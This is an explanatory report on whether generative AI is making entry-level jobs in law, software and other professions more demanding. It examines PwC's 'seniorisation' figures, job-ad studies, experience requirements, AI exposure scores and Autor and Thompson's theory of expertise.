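# Is AI raising the skill level of entry-level professional work? The evidence on hiring, learning and career ladders

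## What would it mean for entry-level work to become senior-level work?

An entry-level job is open to people with little or no experience, and researchers usually identify one by an advertisement that asks for zero to two years. In professions such as law, banking and software engineering, these jobs are the bottom of a career ladder, the sequence of jobs through which a beginner gains the skill and standing of a senior professional. Beginners have traditionally learned the profession while doing routine work for senior colleagues. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, now does a good deal of that work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers, consultancies and economists have argued that this leaves beginners with tasks that used to come years later. The consultancy PwC uses the term "seniorisation" for entry-level jobs coming to require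 skills that employers formerly expected only of experienced staff.

### The first-year law associate

A first-year associate is a newly qualified lawyer at a law firm. Before generative AI, the typical duties were researching points of law and writing them up for a supervising lawyer, summarising contracts and suggesting changes, searching a client's files for material relevant to a lawsuit, and checking the agreements behind a merger (due diligence), according to a recruitment company's list in the National Law Review's *Legal Career* (2018). Associates worked under heavy supervision and billed clients for 1,700 to 2,000 hours a year. In *The making of a modern litigator, part five*, Seyedin-Noor (2026) remembers starting in 1999 in a room full of boxes, reading documents one at a time with a highlighter. Some colleagues did this for two or three years before anyone trusted them with other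 work.

Such memories make the share of the job this took up seem more certain than it is. Remus and Levy, in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), analysed invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and 2015. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review accounted for 4.1% of billed hours, due diligence for 2.0% and legal research for 0.5%, against 28.5% for "legal analysis and strategy". These shares cover partners and associates together, so the figures for first-years were presumably higher. The categories are also loose. One interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for research, so lawyers may bill those hours under another heading.

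Major firms now use AI for research, document review and litigation preparation, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). How well AI does this work depends on how strictly one marks it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which carry out a whole task while a person directs and checks them, rather than AI assistants, which answer or suggest while the person does the task. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 research questions and listed everything a correct answer to each must contain. In one, a Virginia haulier wants to know whether it can stop paying the company that leased it two refrigerated trailers, after the cooling fails and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The correct answer is that it cannot. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every item on the list and its citations hold up. On the live leaderboard,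 Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best model on 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 55.8% of questions fully right. Claude Opus 4.8, which led when Drozdov and colleagues wrote their paper, got 43.8%. A model half a point behind the top one took about five minutes and cost about 59 cents per question.

On longer assignments, there is a wider gap between meeting most requirements and meeting all of them. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests whether agents can produce finished legal work from a set of documents, using tasks from the legal software company Harvey. The best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 27.1% of tasks. A draft like that saves hours, but it still needs a reader who can tell what is missing, which used to be the supervising lawyer's job. In the plainest sense, an entry-level job could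 become a senior one if the associate checks drafts instead of writing them.

### The two products of junior work

Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior work has always served for both billing and training. A firm bills a client for a memo, and the associate who writes it learns skills needed to supervise other people's memos ten years later. *AI is Removing the Work that Taught Lawyers how to Become Lawyers* (Ng, 2026) describes how this training happened. Associates learned to tell useful precedents from ones that only looked relevant by doing research, and to structure an argument by drafting. Comments on their drafts showed them how an answer that had seemed obvious looked to someone who had met the problem many times. Ng, a partner at the firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, concedes that none of this was efficient. Because the training was a by-product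 of the work, a firm that automates its memos can lose the training without having decided to.

The associate picked up mostly tacit knowledge in this way, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught from texts. The rule that settles the trailer question is codified. Under Virginia's commercial code, a business that leases equipment through a finance company must keep paying once it has accepted the goods, whatever goes wrong with them afterwards. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives an example of tacit knowledge from investment banking. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but it takes judgement to choose the right model for a deal or notice an anomaly that the procedure would miss.

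Some evidence suggests that physical closeness to experts matters for this. Ide cites work by Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company to compare young engineers who sat near experienced coworkers with those who did not. The engineers who sat close received more feedback and later wrote better code.

Machines, however, may be able to do some work that relies on tacit knowledge. Remus and Levy pointed out in 2017 that a statistical model fitted to a judge's past decisions may predict the next one, even if the judge could not state the rule behind them. They cautioned that such models struggle with cases unlike those in the data. The distinction between codified and tacit knowledge is therefore a better guide to how people learn a profession than to which of its tasks AI will take over.

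### Four claims

Reports that AI is raising the level of entry-level work tend to run together four claims:

- employers ask for more in advertisements for entry-level jobs;
- the people in those jobs do harder tasks;
- those people are more able than earlier beginners;
- enough of them go on to become competent seniors.

Any of these can be true while another is false. An employer can demand more in an advertisement without changing the job, for instance when so many graduates are competing for few places that it can add requirements and still fill them. A job can also change a great deal while the manager reuses last year's advertisement.

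Doing harder tasks does not make a person more skilled, either. Seyedin-Noor thinks that firms should stop keeping young litigators away from depositions (the questioning of witnesses before trial) for their first three to five years, now that AI has taken over the drudgery. A first-year who questions a witness is certainly doing harder work than one who sorts documents, but she may not do it as well as a fifth-year would. Feng (2026), in *I thought AI would take my legal job*, describes returning to a large Toronto firm as a trainee, when the AI tool Harvey was producing legal analysis so polished that she could not yet confidently judge it. She had to assess the work as a senior lawyer would, without a senior lawyer's ability.

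Juniors can also become more able while their assignments stay the same. Feng, now a first-year associate at another firm, still works where juniors often receive isolated tasks with little background. She uses an approved AI tool to find out what a term means or why a clause takes the form it does, checks the answer against authoritative sources, and then takes a sharper question to a senior lawyer. This is one person's account, from a firm that built its practice around technology, but beginners could plausibly learn faster this way. It also leaves open what "more able" means, because a junior may do better work than her predecessors with the tool but worse work without it.

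The supply of senior professionals depends on how many juniors there are as well as how good they are. Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) disputes a prediction its author kept hearing at law firm conferences, that AI will do juniors' tasks and firms will need far fewer of them. It argues that AI will create more work for firms, including for juniors. If the prediction is right, the profession could run short of partners even if every remaining junior is excellent.

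In Ide's model, the supply of expertise can deteriorate even when every beginner has a job. Each expert's project needs a fixed amount of routine work, which machines and novices share. Each novice works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project needs five units of routine work and machines can do one. Each expert who runs a project then hires four novices. If there are as many novices as experts, only the most skilled quarter of experts can hire, and they train every novice. If machines can do two units instead, each project needs only three novices, so a third of the experts can run projects and every novice still has work. Output rises because more experts are producing. But the top quarter of experts now train only three quarters of the novices. The rest learn from weaker experts, so the next generation is less skilled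 than it would have been.

The result depends on an expert's capacity staying fixed. If AI also cuts supervision time, the best experts can run more projects and may train more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but notes that no one has yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

### Three meanings of deskilling

People use "deskilling" for three different things when they discuss AI and training. The first is job deskilling, a change that lets less skilled people do a job, as when a paralegal with an AI agent handles research that the firm used to give to an associate. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made the classic argument that managers use technology to break skilled work into simple steps for cheaper workers. Economists have replied that technology also raises the skill that many jobs require, as computers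 did when they increased demand for educated workers.

Skill loss is the decline of an ability through disuse, as might happen to a law partner who relies on summaries and stops reading judgments. Missed learning is the failure to acquire an ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it.

Seniorisation raises what a job requires, so its opposite is job deskilling. Skill loss and missed learning concern people, and they can occur while the job itself becomes more demanding. Senior lawyers who worry about training are usually worried about missed learning. *Technology*, an International Bar Association article on young lawyers and AI, quotes one lawyer who argues that people must do the work themselves before they can review it. It also describes a large American firm that has its own AI tools but forbids its junior lawyers to use them, so that colleagues can judge the juniors'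 performance. The juniors learn the tools later, once they have the legal skills. The firm has kept junior tasks unchanged in the hope of producing competent seniors.

Missed learning is also harder to detect than lost skill. Researchers can detect lost skill by testing the same professionals before and after a period of relying on AI. Beginners have no such baseline, so researchers need to compare them with a similar group who learned without AI.

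### What the data can show

Job advertisements are the obvious source of evidence on what employers ask for. They are plentiful and carry dates, but they don't show who got the job or what that person went on to do. Researchers also use them to identify which firms have adopted AI, though Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, thinks this method probably misses a good deal of actual use.

Résumés follow people from one job to the next, so they can help show whether juniors become seniors. But they record job titles, which are a weak sign of skill. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026) describes a study by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín in which the share of junior positions shrank as firms' exposure to generative AI rose, while the share of mid-level positions grew by a similar amount. They attribute this to firms promoting less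 experienced employees, which they say lowers mid-level wages. Those employees' résumés show better titles, but not whether they have the skill that used to go with them.

Payroll records show each employee's age and occupation. Chandar and two co-authors used records from the payroll company ADP, which cover enough people to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in particular kinds of job and to compare different jobs within the same firm. Comparing within a firm helps rule out causes that would affect all its staff, such as a bad year for the business. But payroll records don't include tasks or skill, and researchers have to use age as a proxy for experience. The records are also private, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

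Public household surveys include few young workers in any one occupation, so it is hard to tell a real change in that group from chance. The results of firm surveys depend on the wording of the questions and on which firms reply. Chandar compares a US Census Bureau survey, in which about 10% of firms used AI, with an index from the payments company Ramp, which put adoption near 44%. The Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and 16% of firms answered. Ramp counted paid AI subscriptions among its own customers, who may be quicker than most firms to buy new technology.

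The evidence is weakest on the tasks themselves. In October 2025, Chandar wrote that economists did not know how workers' tasks change after they adopt AI. Data on job advertisements or headcount are therefore at best indirect evidence that juniors do harder work.

Payroll records and résumés also contain little about AI, so researchers need some way to decide which jobs it could affect. Most use an AI exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. These scores are usually based on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for office work, reproduces part of the entry for lawyers, which includes interpreting laws for clients, preparing legal briefs, representing clients in court and supervising legal assistants.

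Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors count a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or software built on one would at least halve the time it takes. If a rater decides that interpreting laws and preparing briefs are exposed and the other two tasks are not, an occupation made up of just those four tasks would score 0.5. Other researchers have matched different evidence to O\*NET. Michael Webb used patents; Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used a list of AI capabilities; and Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic used conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Equitable Growth gives each method's score for computer programmers.

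| Score | What the researchers compare | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | wording of patents with tasks | 94 (more automatable tasks than 94% of occupations) |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | AI capabilities with human abilities | 1.272 (manicurists: 0.034) |
| Eloundou and co-authors | time needed for a task with and without a language model | 0.9 (at least 90% of tasks) |
| Handa and colleagues | conversations with Claude with tasks | 0.061 (6.1% of conversations) |

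All four are measures of exposure, and no two are on the same scale. A high score does not by itself mean that jobs will be lost. Eloundou's group, for example, counts a task the same way whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. Chandar is more confident in the scores than many critics. He points out that the predictions of Eloundou's group closely matched how people later used Microsoft's Copilot, and that a worthless score would not predict changes in employment. Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro, whose work Equitable Growth summarises, found that no single score predicts job losses accurately and that several together may do better.

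The scores have a more basic limitation for studying beginners. O\*NET has one list of tasks for lawyers, so a first-year associate and the partner who supervises her receive the same exposure score, although one may spend the week summarising contracts and the other in court. Chandar says researchers still need to measure differences by seniority. Until they do, a study that finds AI affecting juniors and seniors differently has to use other data to tell the two groups apart, such as workers' ages or job titles.

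## Are employers asking more of beginners than they used to?

Employers could ask more of beginners in two ways that would show up in job advertisements. They could ask for senior skills in entry-level jobs, which is what PwC means by seniorisation. They could also ask for more years of experience, which would leave fewer jobs open to beginners. Either change would make it harder for new graduates to get hired, but only the demand for senior skills would mean that entry-level work itself is becoming more senior.

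The best-known evidence on skills comes from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. PwC analysed more than a billion online job ads from 27 countries, using a database run by the company Lightcast, but its analysis of skills in entry-level jobs covers only American ads.

### PwC's definitions

PwC uses the usual cut-off of two years' experience for entry-level ads. It sorts occupations into four groups by AI exposure, using its own update of the score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Lawyers get 0.974 out of 1, which puts them among the most exposed occupations. PwC then compares the skills that employers listed in 2019 with those they listed in 2025, using these definitions:

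- a skill is "new" to an occupation if its entry-level ads mention the skill more than 10 times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019;
- a skill is "traditionally senior" if, in 2019, ads for experienced workers in the same exposure group mentioned it more than 50 times and entry-level ads mentioned it no more than five times;
- an entry-level ad is "seniorised" if it contains at least 10 mentions of a skill that is both new and traditionally senior.

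The definition of "seniorised" is puzzling because hardly any ad mentions the same skill 10 times. PwC's longer report describes seniorised jobs differently, as roles that now require more than 10 new, traditionally senior skills. PwC most likely adds up the mentions across all of an occupation's entry-level ads and labels those ads as a group. Traditionally senior skills include strategic decision-making, people management, mentorship and resourcefulness.

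In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the new skills in entry-level ads were traditionally senior, compared with 7% in the least exposed occupations. PwC's headline claim that the most exposed entry-level jobs are seven times more likely to require senior skills comes from dividing the first figure by the second. In the most exposed occupations, entry-level ads asking for traditionally senior skills grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level ads fell by 10%.

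The sevenfold figure compares entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as junior data analyst, with jobs that AI barely touches. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’*, writes that the exposed jobs are "now 7x more likely" to require traditionally senior skills, which can be misread as a change since 2019. A comparison with 2019 would mean little anyway, because a skill counts as traditionally senior only if entry-level ads hardly mentioned it that year.

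The 52% is also a share of new skills, so it doesn't show how many ads ask for senior ones. PwC counts each skill once, whether 11 ads mention it or 11,000. The same chart shows a much smaller gap in new skills of any kind. The average occupation gained 207 in the most exposed group and 144 in the least exposed, a ratio of 1.4. Lichtenberg describes the redrawn jobs as requiring a 22-year-old to have the abilities of a 35-year-old, but a list of keywords that includes resourcefulness is weak evidence for that.

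### The trouble with counting mentions

PwC's thresholds are all counts of mentions rather than shares of ads, so whether a skill passes depends partly on how many ads the occupation has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two occupations each had 1,000 entry-level ads in 2019, and 0.5% of them (five) mentioned some senior skill, a different one in each occupation. By 2025 the share has risen to 0.8% in both. One occupation now has 1,350 ads, so about 11 mention its skill, and the skill passes the 10-mention threshold. The other has 900 ads, so only about seven mention its skill, and it does not pass.

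Employers in the two occupations raised their demands by the same amount, yet PwC's method classes the one that grew by 35% as seniorised and the one that shrank by 10% as non-seniorised. Growth helps an occupation count as seniorised, so some of the difference in growth between the two groups comes from the definition. This effect matters only for skills near the threshold, and PwC's charts don't show how many of those there are. The description in PwC's longer report doesn't remove the problem, because each of the 10 skills would still have to reach the same count to qualify as new.

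The label "traditionally senior" has a similar weakness. If a skill appeared in one ad in 10,000 at every level of experience, it would appear in 60 of 600,000 ads for experienced workers and four of 40,000 entry-level ads. PwC would call the skill traditionally senior, even though employers asked both groups for it at the same rate. PwC acknowledges that there are more ads for experienced workers, but considers the effect small because it counts each skill only once. That stops a very common skill from dominating the total, but it doesn't affect which skills get the label.

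The limit of five mentions is also surprisingly low. If PwC applied its definition as written, at most five entry-level ads in the most exposed group mentioned "people management" in 2019, and at most five mentioned "mentorship". PwC's American data contains 449 million ads across all years. Employers may have begun asking beginners for these skills only recently, or Lightcast may have changed how it labels skills, so that a request it once filed under another name now looks new.

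The 2019 baseline makes it harder to link the change to AI. ChatGPT came out almost three years after the end of that year, and the pandemic and a boom and bust in technology hiring happened in between. PwC gives only the start and end points for its seniorised group, so most of the growth could have happened before generative AI was in use.

Employers also changed how they wrote job ads during this time. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, found that about 40% of American ads on the site named a specific number of years of experience in April 2022, and 30% did two years later. In fields that usually require a degree, the share fell from 66% to 44%. Employers were dropping degree requirements too, and Indeed's researchers thought that one reason was a move towards "skills-first hiring". Replacing a degree requirement with a list of abilities adds new skills to an ad without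 asking more of applicants. Ads that no longer state a number of years drop out of PwC's entry-level sample, so the samples for 2019 and 2025 may contain different kinds of employer.

PwC does have a measure based on shares, which it takes from the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray. It adds up the changes in the share of an occupation's ads that mention each skill, counting increases and decreases alike. In PwC's example, one skill goes from 50 ads in 100 to 65 and another from 30 to 25, which gives 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Between 2019 and 2025, skills changed 2.2 times as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, compared with about 1.25 times as much between 2019 and 2023.

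This result is more reliable because the growth of an occupation doesn't distort it in the same way, and its timing better fits the spread of generative AI. But it covers jobs at all levels of seniority. It also doesn't distinguish between added and dropped requirements, so an employer who stops asking for people management affects the result as much as one who starts.

PwC also has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises companies on reorganising their workforces, and its report recommends that business leaders redesign onboarding, mentoring and training for junior staff. PwC is sometimes careful about causes, and in a note to its chart of entry-level ads it warns against concluding that AI is behind the slower growth in exposed occupations. The seniorisation analysis would be much more convincing if it used shares of ads and gave results for each year.

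### Rewritten jobs

A list of skills shows what qualities an employer wants, but not what the employee will do all day. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examines the tasks that employers describe. It uses a sample of about 9.4 million ads, drawn from 188 million posted between January 2021 and June 2025. Like PwC's, the ads are Lightcast's American ones, so the evidence is not fully independent of PwC's.

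One language model picked out three to ten tasks from each ad. Another judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes, the test that Eloundou's group used. A task counted fully if an ordinary AI tool was enough, and half if the employer would need extra software built around it. Tasks that draw on specialised skills got twice the weight of others. An ad for a senior technical consultant who builds web applications scored 0.87 out of 1. An ad for a junior shop assistant scored 0.07, because AI could help only with monitoring stock, and then only with extra software.

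After the release of ChatGPT, employers' job ads described slightly less work that AI can speed up. Average exposure fell from 0.404 to 0.389 across all ads, and from 0.435 to 0.419 in ads that the researchers classed as junior.

The average can fall because employers advertise different jobs or because they change the tasks in the same jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all ads are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for care workers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. If analysts drop to 40% of ads and no jobs are rewritten, the average falls by 0.06. If the mix stays the same but employers rewrite the analyst jobs so that their exposure drops to 0.7, it falls by 0.05. If both happen, it falls by 0.10 rather than 0.11, because the rewriting affects fewer ads. The 0.01 difference is called an interaction.

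Wang and colleagues did this calculation for thousands of combinations of occupation, industry and seniority. They took 2021 as the baseline and added up the size of each effect from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. Changes in hiring accounted for 52% of the total, rewritten jobs for 39.5% and the interaction between the two for 8.5%. When they repeated the analysis within each industry, to remove the effect of hiring moving between industries, the contribution of rewriting was about the same.

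Changed hiring accounted for 71% among senior ads and 60% among junior ads, rewriting for 24% and 18%, and the interaction for 5% and 22%. Wang and colleagues emphasise that junior jobs are changing through a broader mix of channels. They are, but this depends on the large interaction, and rewriting on its own accounted for a smaller share among junior ads than among senior ones.

The junior interaction came mainly from kinds of job in which junior hiring grew while exposure fell, and from others in which it shrank while exposure rose. The junior jobs that employers expanded were therefore often ones in which they described less work that AI could do. This resembles PwC's finding that seniorised jobs are the ones growing, but the method doesn't depend on 10 mentions of a skill.

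Wang and colleagues also use an unusual definition of junior jobs. They rely on Lightcast, which classes an ad as junior only if the title or text clearly says so, and puts ads without such wording in an intermediate group. Of the 9.4 million ads, 8.1 million are intermediate and only about 655,000 are junior. An ad that asks for one year's experience but never uses a word like "junior" could therefore count as entry-level in PwC's analysis and intermediate in theirs.

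Most importantly, the study measures whether tasks changed, not whether they became harder. An employer who has a trainee negotiate with clients instead of drafting reports lowers the job's exposure, but so does one who has her count stock. Greeting customers and handling cash, neither of which is senior work, both count as unexposed in the shop assistant's ad.

Senior ads have an average exposure score of 0.582, against 0.426 for junior ads. If exposure is any guide to what senior people do, a fall in the exposure of junior jobs makes them less like senior work, which is another reason to doubt that lower exposure means greater difficulty. PwC uses a separate method to judge whether AI makes an occupation more expert ("professionalised") or less so ("democratised").

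### Experience creep

Years of experience are a cruder measure than skills or tasks, but they are harder for employers to state vaguely. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code examined ads for software developers in a study of whether computer science is still a good choice for women. According to Girls Who Code, the study covers tens of millions of job ads, along with focus groups and the career histories of women with computer science degrees. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its main figures. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) covers a wider range of technology jobs, including IT support, and compares them with the rest of the economy.

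| Ads | Experience asked for | 2022 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Burning Glass) | two years or less | 19.3% | 14.1% (2026) |
| Software developers (Burning Glass) | ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% (2026) |
| Technology jobs (Indeed) | one year or less | 17% | 18% (2025) |
| Technology jobs (Indeed) | two to four years | 46% | 40% (2025) |
| Technology jobs (Indeed) | five years or more | 37% | 42% (2025) |
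| All other jobs (Indeed) | five years or more | 16% | 11% (2025) |

Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, calls the shift in technology jobs "experience creep" (Zillman, 2026, *How AI and ‘experience creep’ are making it harder for new graduates*).

The studies seem to disagree about beginner jobs, whose share of ads fell by about a quarter in the Burning Glass figures and held steady in Indeed's. Ads that ask for exactly two years of experience may explain some of the difference, since Burning Glass counts them as beginner jobs and Indeed puts them in its middle group. If so, employers have mostly cut back on jobs for people with about two years of experience, and new graduates have kept their share of the ads. Indeed's percentages also leave out ads that don't mention experience.

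The job site Indeed reports that the number of technology ads fell by more than half in the three years to May 2025, so a steady 18% share means about half as many openings for beginners as before. Burning Glass estimates that entry-level software ads have fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release.

A rise in the share of job ads that require years of experience can mean that employers expect more of beginners, or only that they are advertising fewer beginner jobs. If a company advertises ten programming jobs, three of them for beginners, and the next year drops those three and reposts the other seven unchanged, a larger share of its ads will require long experience, but no beginner job will have become more demanding. PwC's analysis has faults, but it does cover the content of ads that are still open to beginners.

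Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, told Lichtenberg that "the bar is going up" and that more people will need the rigorous training of a computer science degree. The figures on years of experience support only the narrower claim that beginners can apply for fewer software jobs. Advertised pay is also inconclusive. Between early 2022 and early 2026, median pay in entry-level software ads rose by a fifth before inflation, from about $95,000 to $114,000. That could be because the remaining jobs demand more of beginners or because the worst-paid ones disappeared. Pay for senior developers rose faster, by 26%.

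Rao attributes the decline to AI. She says that it is statistically significant and also appears among paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists. She accepts that some of it is a correction after technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, but thinks that this can't explain the size of the fall or its spread to other occupations. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out overhiring.

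The timing in her own study fits poorly with the AI explanation. In early 2022, the share of software ads for people with two years' experience or less was 8.6 percentage points higher than the share for people with ten or more. By early 2023, according to Lichtenberg, the share for the more experienced group had overtaken the share for beginners, and in early 2026 it was 1.8 points higher. At least 8.6 of the 10.4 points of change therefore came in about the first year, by the end of which ChatGPT had been available for a few months at most. Few companies can have reorganised their hiring around it that quickly.

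Indeed's data point to a different date. Technology ads began to fall in mid-2022, but technology employers started asking for more experience only in early 2023, and employers in other fields asked for less. Indeed's researchers therefore think that AI may have played a part. Technology companies are more comfortable with AI, and may be automating tasks that juniors used to do or paying more for people who can fit AI into their work. However, experience requirements also eased in marketing, human resources and administrative work, where current AI can do many of the tasks. If AI were the main reason, one would expect requirements to have tightened at least somewhat in those fields.

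Ullrich's simpler explanation is that in an employer's market, companies can ask for several years' experience and still find people, so they have little reason to hire beginners. She is not convinced that AI tools are directly to blame. Companies may also be spending less on staff because they are spending so much on AI infrastructure, and she finds the two effects very hard to separate.

### From the advertisement to the job

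Dan Priest, PwC's chief AI officer in the United States, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that the firm's data show only how employers' demand is changing. Wang and colleagues say the same of their own study, and add that job ads contain no information about people who are already employed.

Job ads can exaggerate how much a job has changed. Indeed's researchers found that employers increasingly mention AI, but according to eWeek's *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds*, many ads say only "AI" or "GenAI" and few name a particular tool. Some refer to AI in the recruitment process rather than in the job's core tasks. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, said that many employers want to show interest in AI without necessarily knowing what they would do with it. "Strategic decision-making" in an ad for a junior analyst may be just as vague. Some employers probably also draft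 their ads with a chatbot, which can add impressive skills that no manager asked for.

Beginners can also face a higher standard without any change in the wording of job ads. In May 2026, people with six to nine years' experience sent 62% of their applications on Indeed to entry-level jobs, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. If an employer hires one of them, a beginner loses the job to someone far more experienced than the ad required. Zillman notes that technology companies can currently hire experienced staff at beginners' pay.

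Part of that 62%, however, comes from how Indeed now defines entry-level work. Indeed Hiring Lab now classifies ads by the responsibilities and training involved instead of by job title and stated years of experience. On this definition, 46% of American ads are entry-level, 40% are mid-level and 14% are senior. The entry-level group includes work that many people do for their whole careers, such as long-haul trucking and assisting teachers. An experienced truck driver who applies for another driving job is not taking a graduate's place. These entry-level ads fell by 6.2% between January 2025 and May 2026, a much smaller decline than in software.

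Researchers could close some of this gap by linking each ad to records of the person hired, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Those records would show how much experience new employees had, what they were paid and how soon they were promoted.

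## Does AI leave people the harder tasks or the easier ones?

Job ads can show that an employer has rewritten a beginner's job, but not whether the new work is harder. Economists address that question by asking which tasks a technology takes over and how difficult the remaining ones are. Much of this research builds on *Expertise* (2025), in which the economist David Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson study four decades of computerisation. Their theory explains how the same technology can make one job more demanding and another easier.

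### A job as a bundle of tasks

Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to do particular tasks. It raises pay only if the result is worth money to someone and few people can achieve it. In teaching slides also titled *Expertise* (2026), they compare crossing guards, whose median pay is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both direct traffic, but most adults could work as crossing guards after a short briefing.

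The theory ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty. A worker can do any task up to her own level and none above it, so an experienced accountant can do a bookkeeper's work but not the reverse. Each occupation combines tasks of different difficulty, and everyone in it has to do all of them. Professionals usually file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Once a machine takes over a task, people in the occupation no longer need to be able to do it.

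Suppose a job has four tasks that score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for difficulty, an average of 5. If software takes over the two easiest tasks, the average difficulty of the remaining two is 7. If it takes over the two hardest, the average is 3. An exposure score that measures only the share of tasks taken over would be 0.5 in both cases.

Pay and employment move in opposite directions. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers can do a job whose tasks have an average difficulty of 5, while 20 can manage an average of 7 and 70 can manage 3. If software takes over the easy tasks, the average rises from 5 to 7 and the number of qualified people halves. Employers compete for those who are left, so pay rises, and fewer people work in the occupation. If software takes over the hard tasks, the average falls to 3 and 30 more people in every 100 qualify. The occupation grows, and the newcomers hold down the pay of those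 already in it. In most earlier accounts, automation reduces the demand for workers, so pay and employment fall together.

This example uses average difficulty, as Autor and Thompson do in their data. In their formal model, however, every worker must do all the remaining tasks, so the hardest one determines who can do the job. They mention using the average instead in a footnote, but the difference matters a good deal for beginners. If software takes over the tasks that score 2 and 4, the hardest task still scores 8, so anyone who qualified before still qualifies. Pay rises in the model because workers produce more once machines do the easier tasks. Employment in the occupation stays level, falling only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

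In the strict version of the theory, automating the easy tasks leaves workers with harder work on average but doesn't raise the skill needed to enter the job. Automating the hardest tasks lowers the skill needed by either measure, because the maximum falls from 8 to 4 and the average from 5 to 3.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

*Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers by Autor and Thompson, uses accounting clerks and inventory clerks as its main example of how automation can leave people with harder or easier tasks. In 1980, both spent much of their time on routine work that computers would later do. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Software took over most of the filing and arithmetic, leaving them with discrepancies and other problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices.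 Scanners and stock-management systems took over the tracking and calculations, leaving them mainly with counting and shelving.

| 1980 to 2018, United States | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| People employed | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (+175%) |

Both occupations moved as the theory predicts, but other explanations are possible. Companies need only so much bookkeeping, so if each clerk does more of it, they may hire fewer clerks, whatever skill the remaining work requires. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's work rises strongly when the occupation becomes more productive, though they concede that the alternative is plausible.

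They also tested the theory on 303 American occupations, using vocabulary to measure how difficult the tasks were. "Elasticity" is a rare word that appears mainly in economics, so a task description containing it probably requires specialist training. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on all sorts of subjects, so it is weak evidence of specialist training. They scored the tasks in a government dictionary of occupations from 1977 and in the 2018 version of O\*NET, then used software that compares the meaning of sentences to work out which tasks had disappeared and which were new. The measure is crude and underrates managers, for instance, because their official task lists are full of plain phrases like "improve efficiency".

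When the expertise required by an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew about 1.8% more and its employment about 5% less than in other occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs, whether or not the new tasks were difficult.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's average difficulty would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay closely followed these predictions. Employment did so only after they excluded four occupations that had almost collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They excluded these because their model assumes every occupation keeps some work that machines can't do. Their evidence is therefore stronger for pay than for employment. The exclusion also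 suggests that the theory may not hold for jobs that AI can do almost entirely.

Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses, where stock-management systems took over most of the mental work and left workers with physical tasks that almost anyone could do. The company is now trying to automate those tasks with robots, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

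### Professionalised and democratised jobs

PwC applies the theory to AI in the same report that introduced seniorised entry-level ads. It calls a job "professionalised" if AI takes over the more basic tasks and leaves people the expert ones. For example, a recruiter whose software screens CVs can spend more time negotiating contracts, and a lawyer who no longer summarises documents can concentrate on building a case for court. A job is "democratised" if AI takes over the more expert tasks, as with loan officers, finance managers, medical secretaries and software developers. PwC classifies 22% of advertised jobs worldwide as professionalised and 52% as democratised. The remaining 26% have little exposure to AI.

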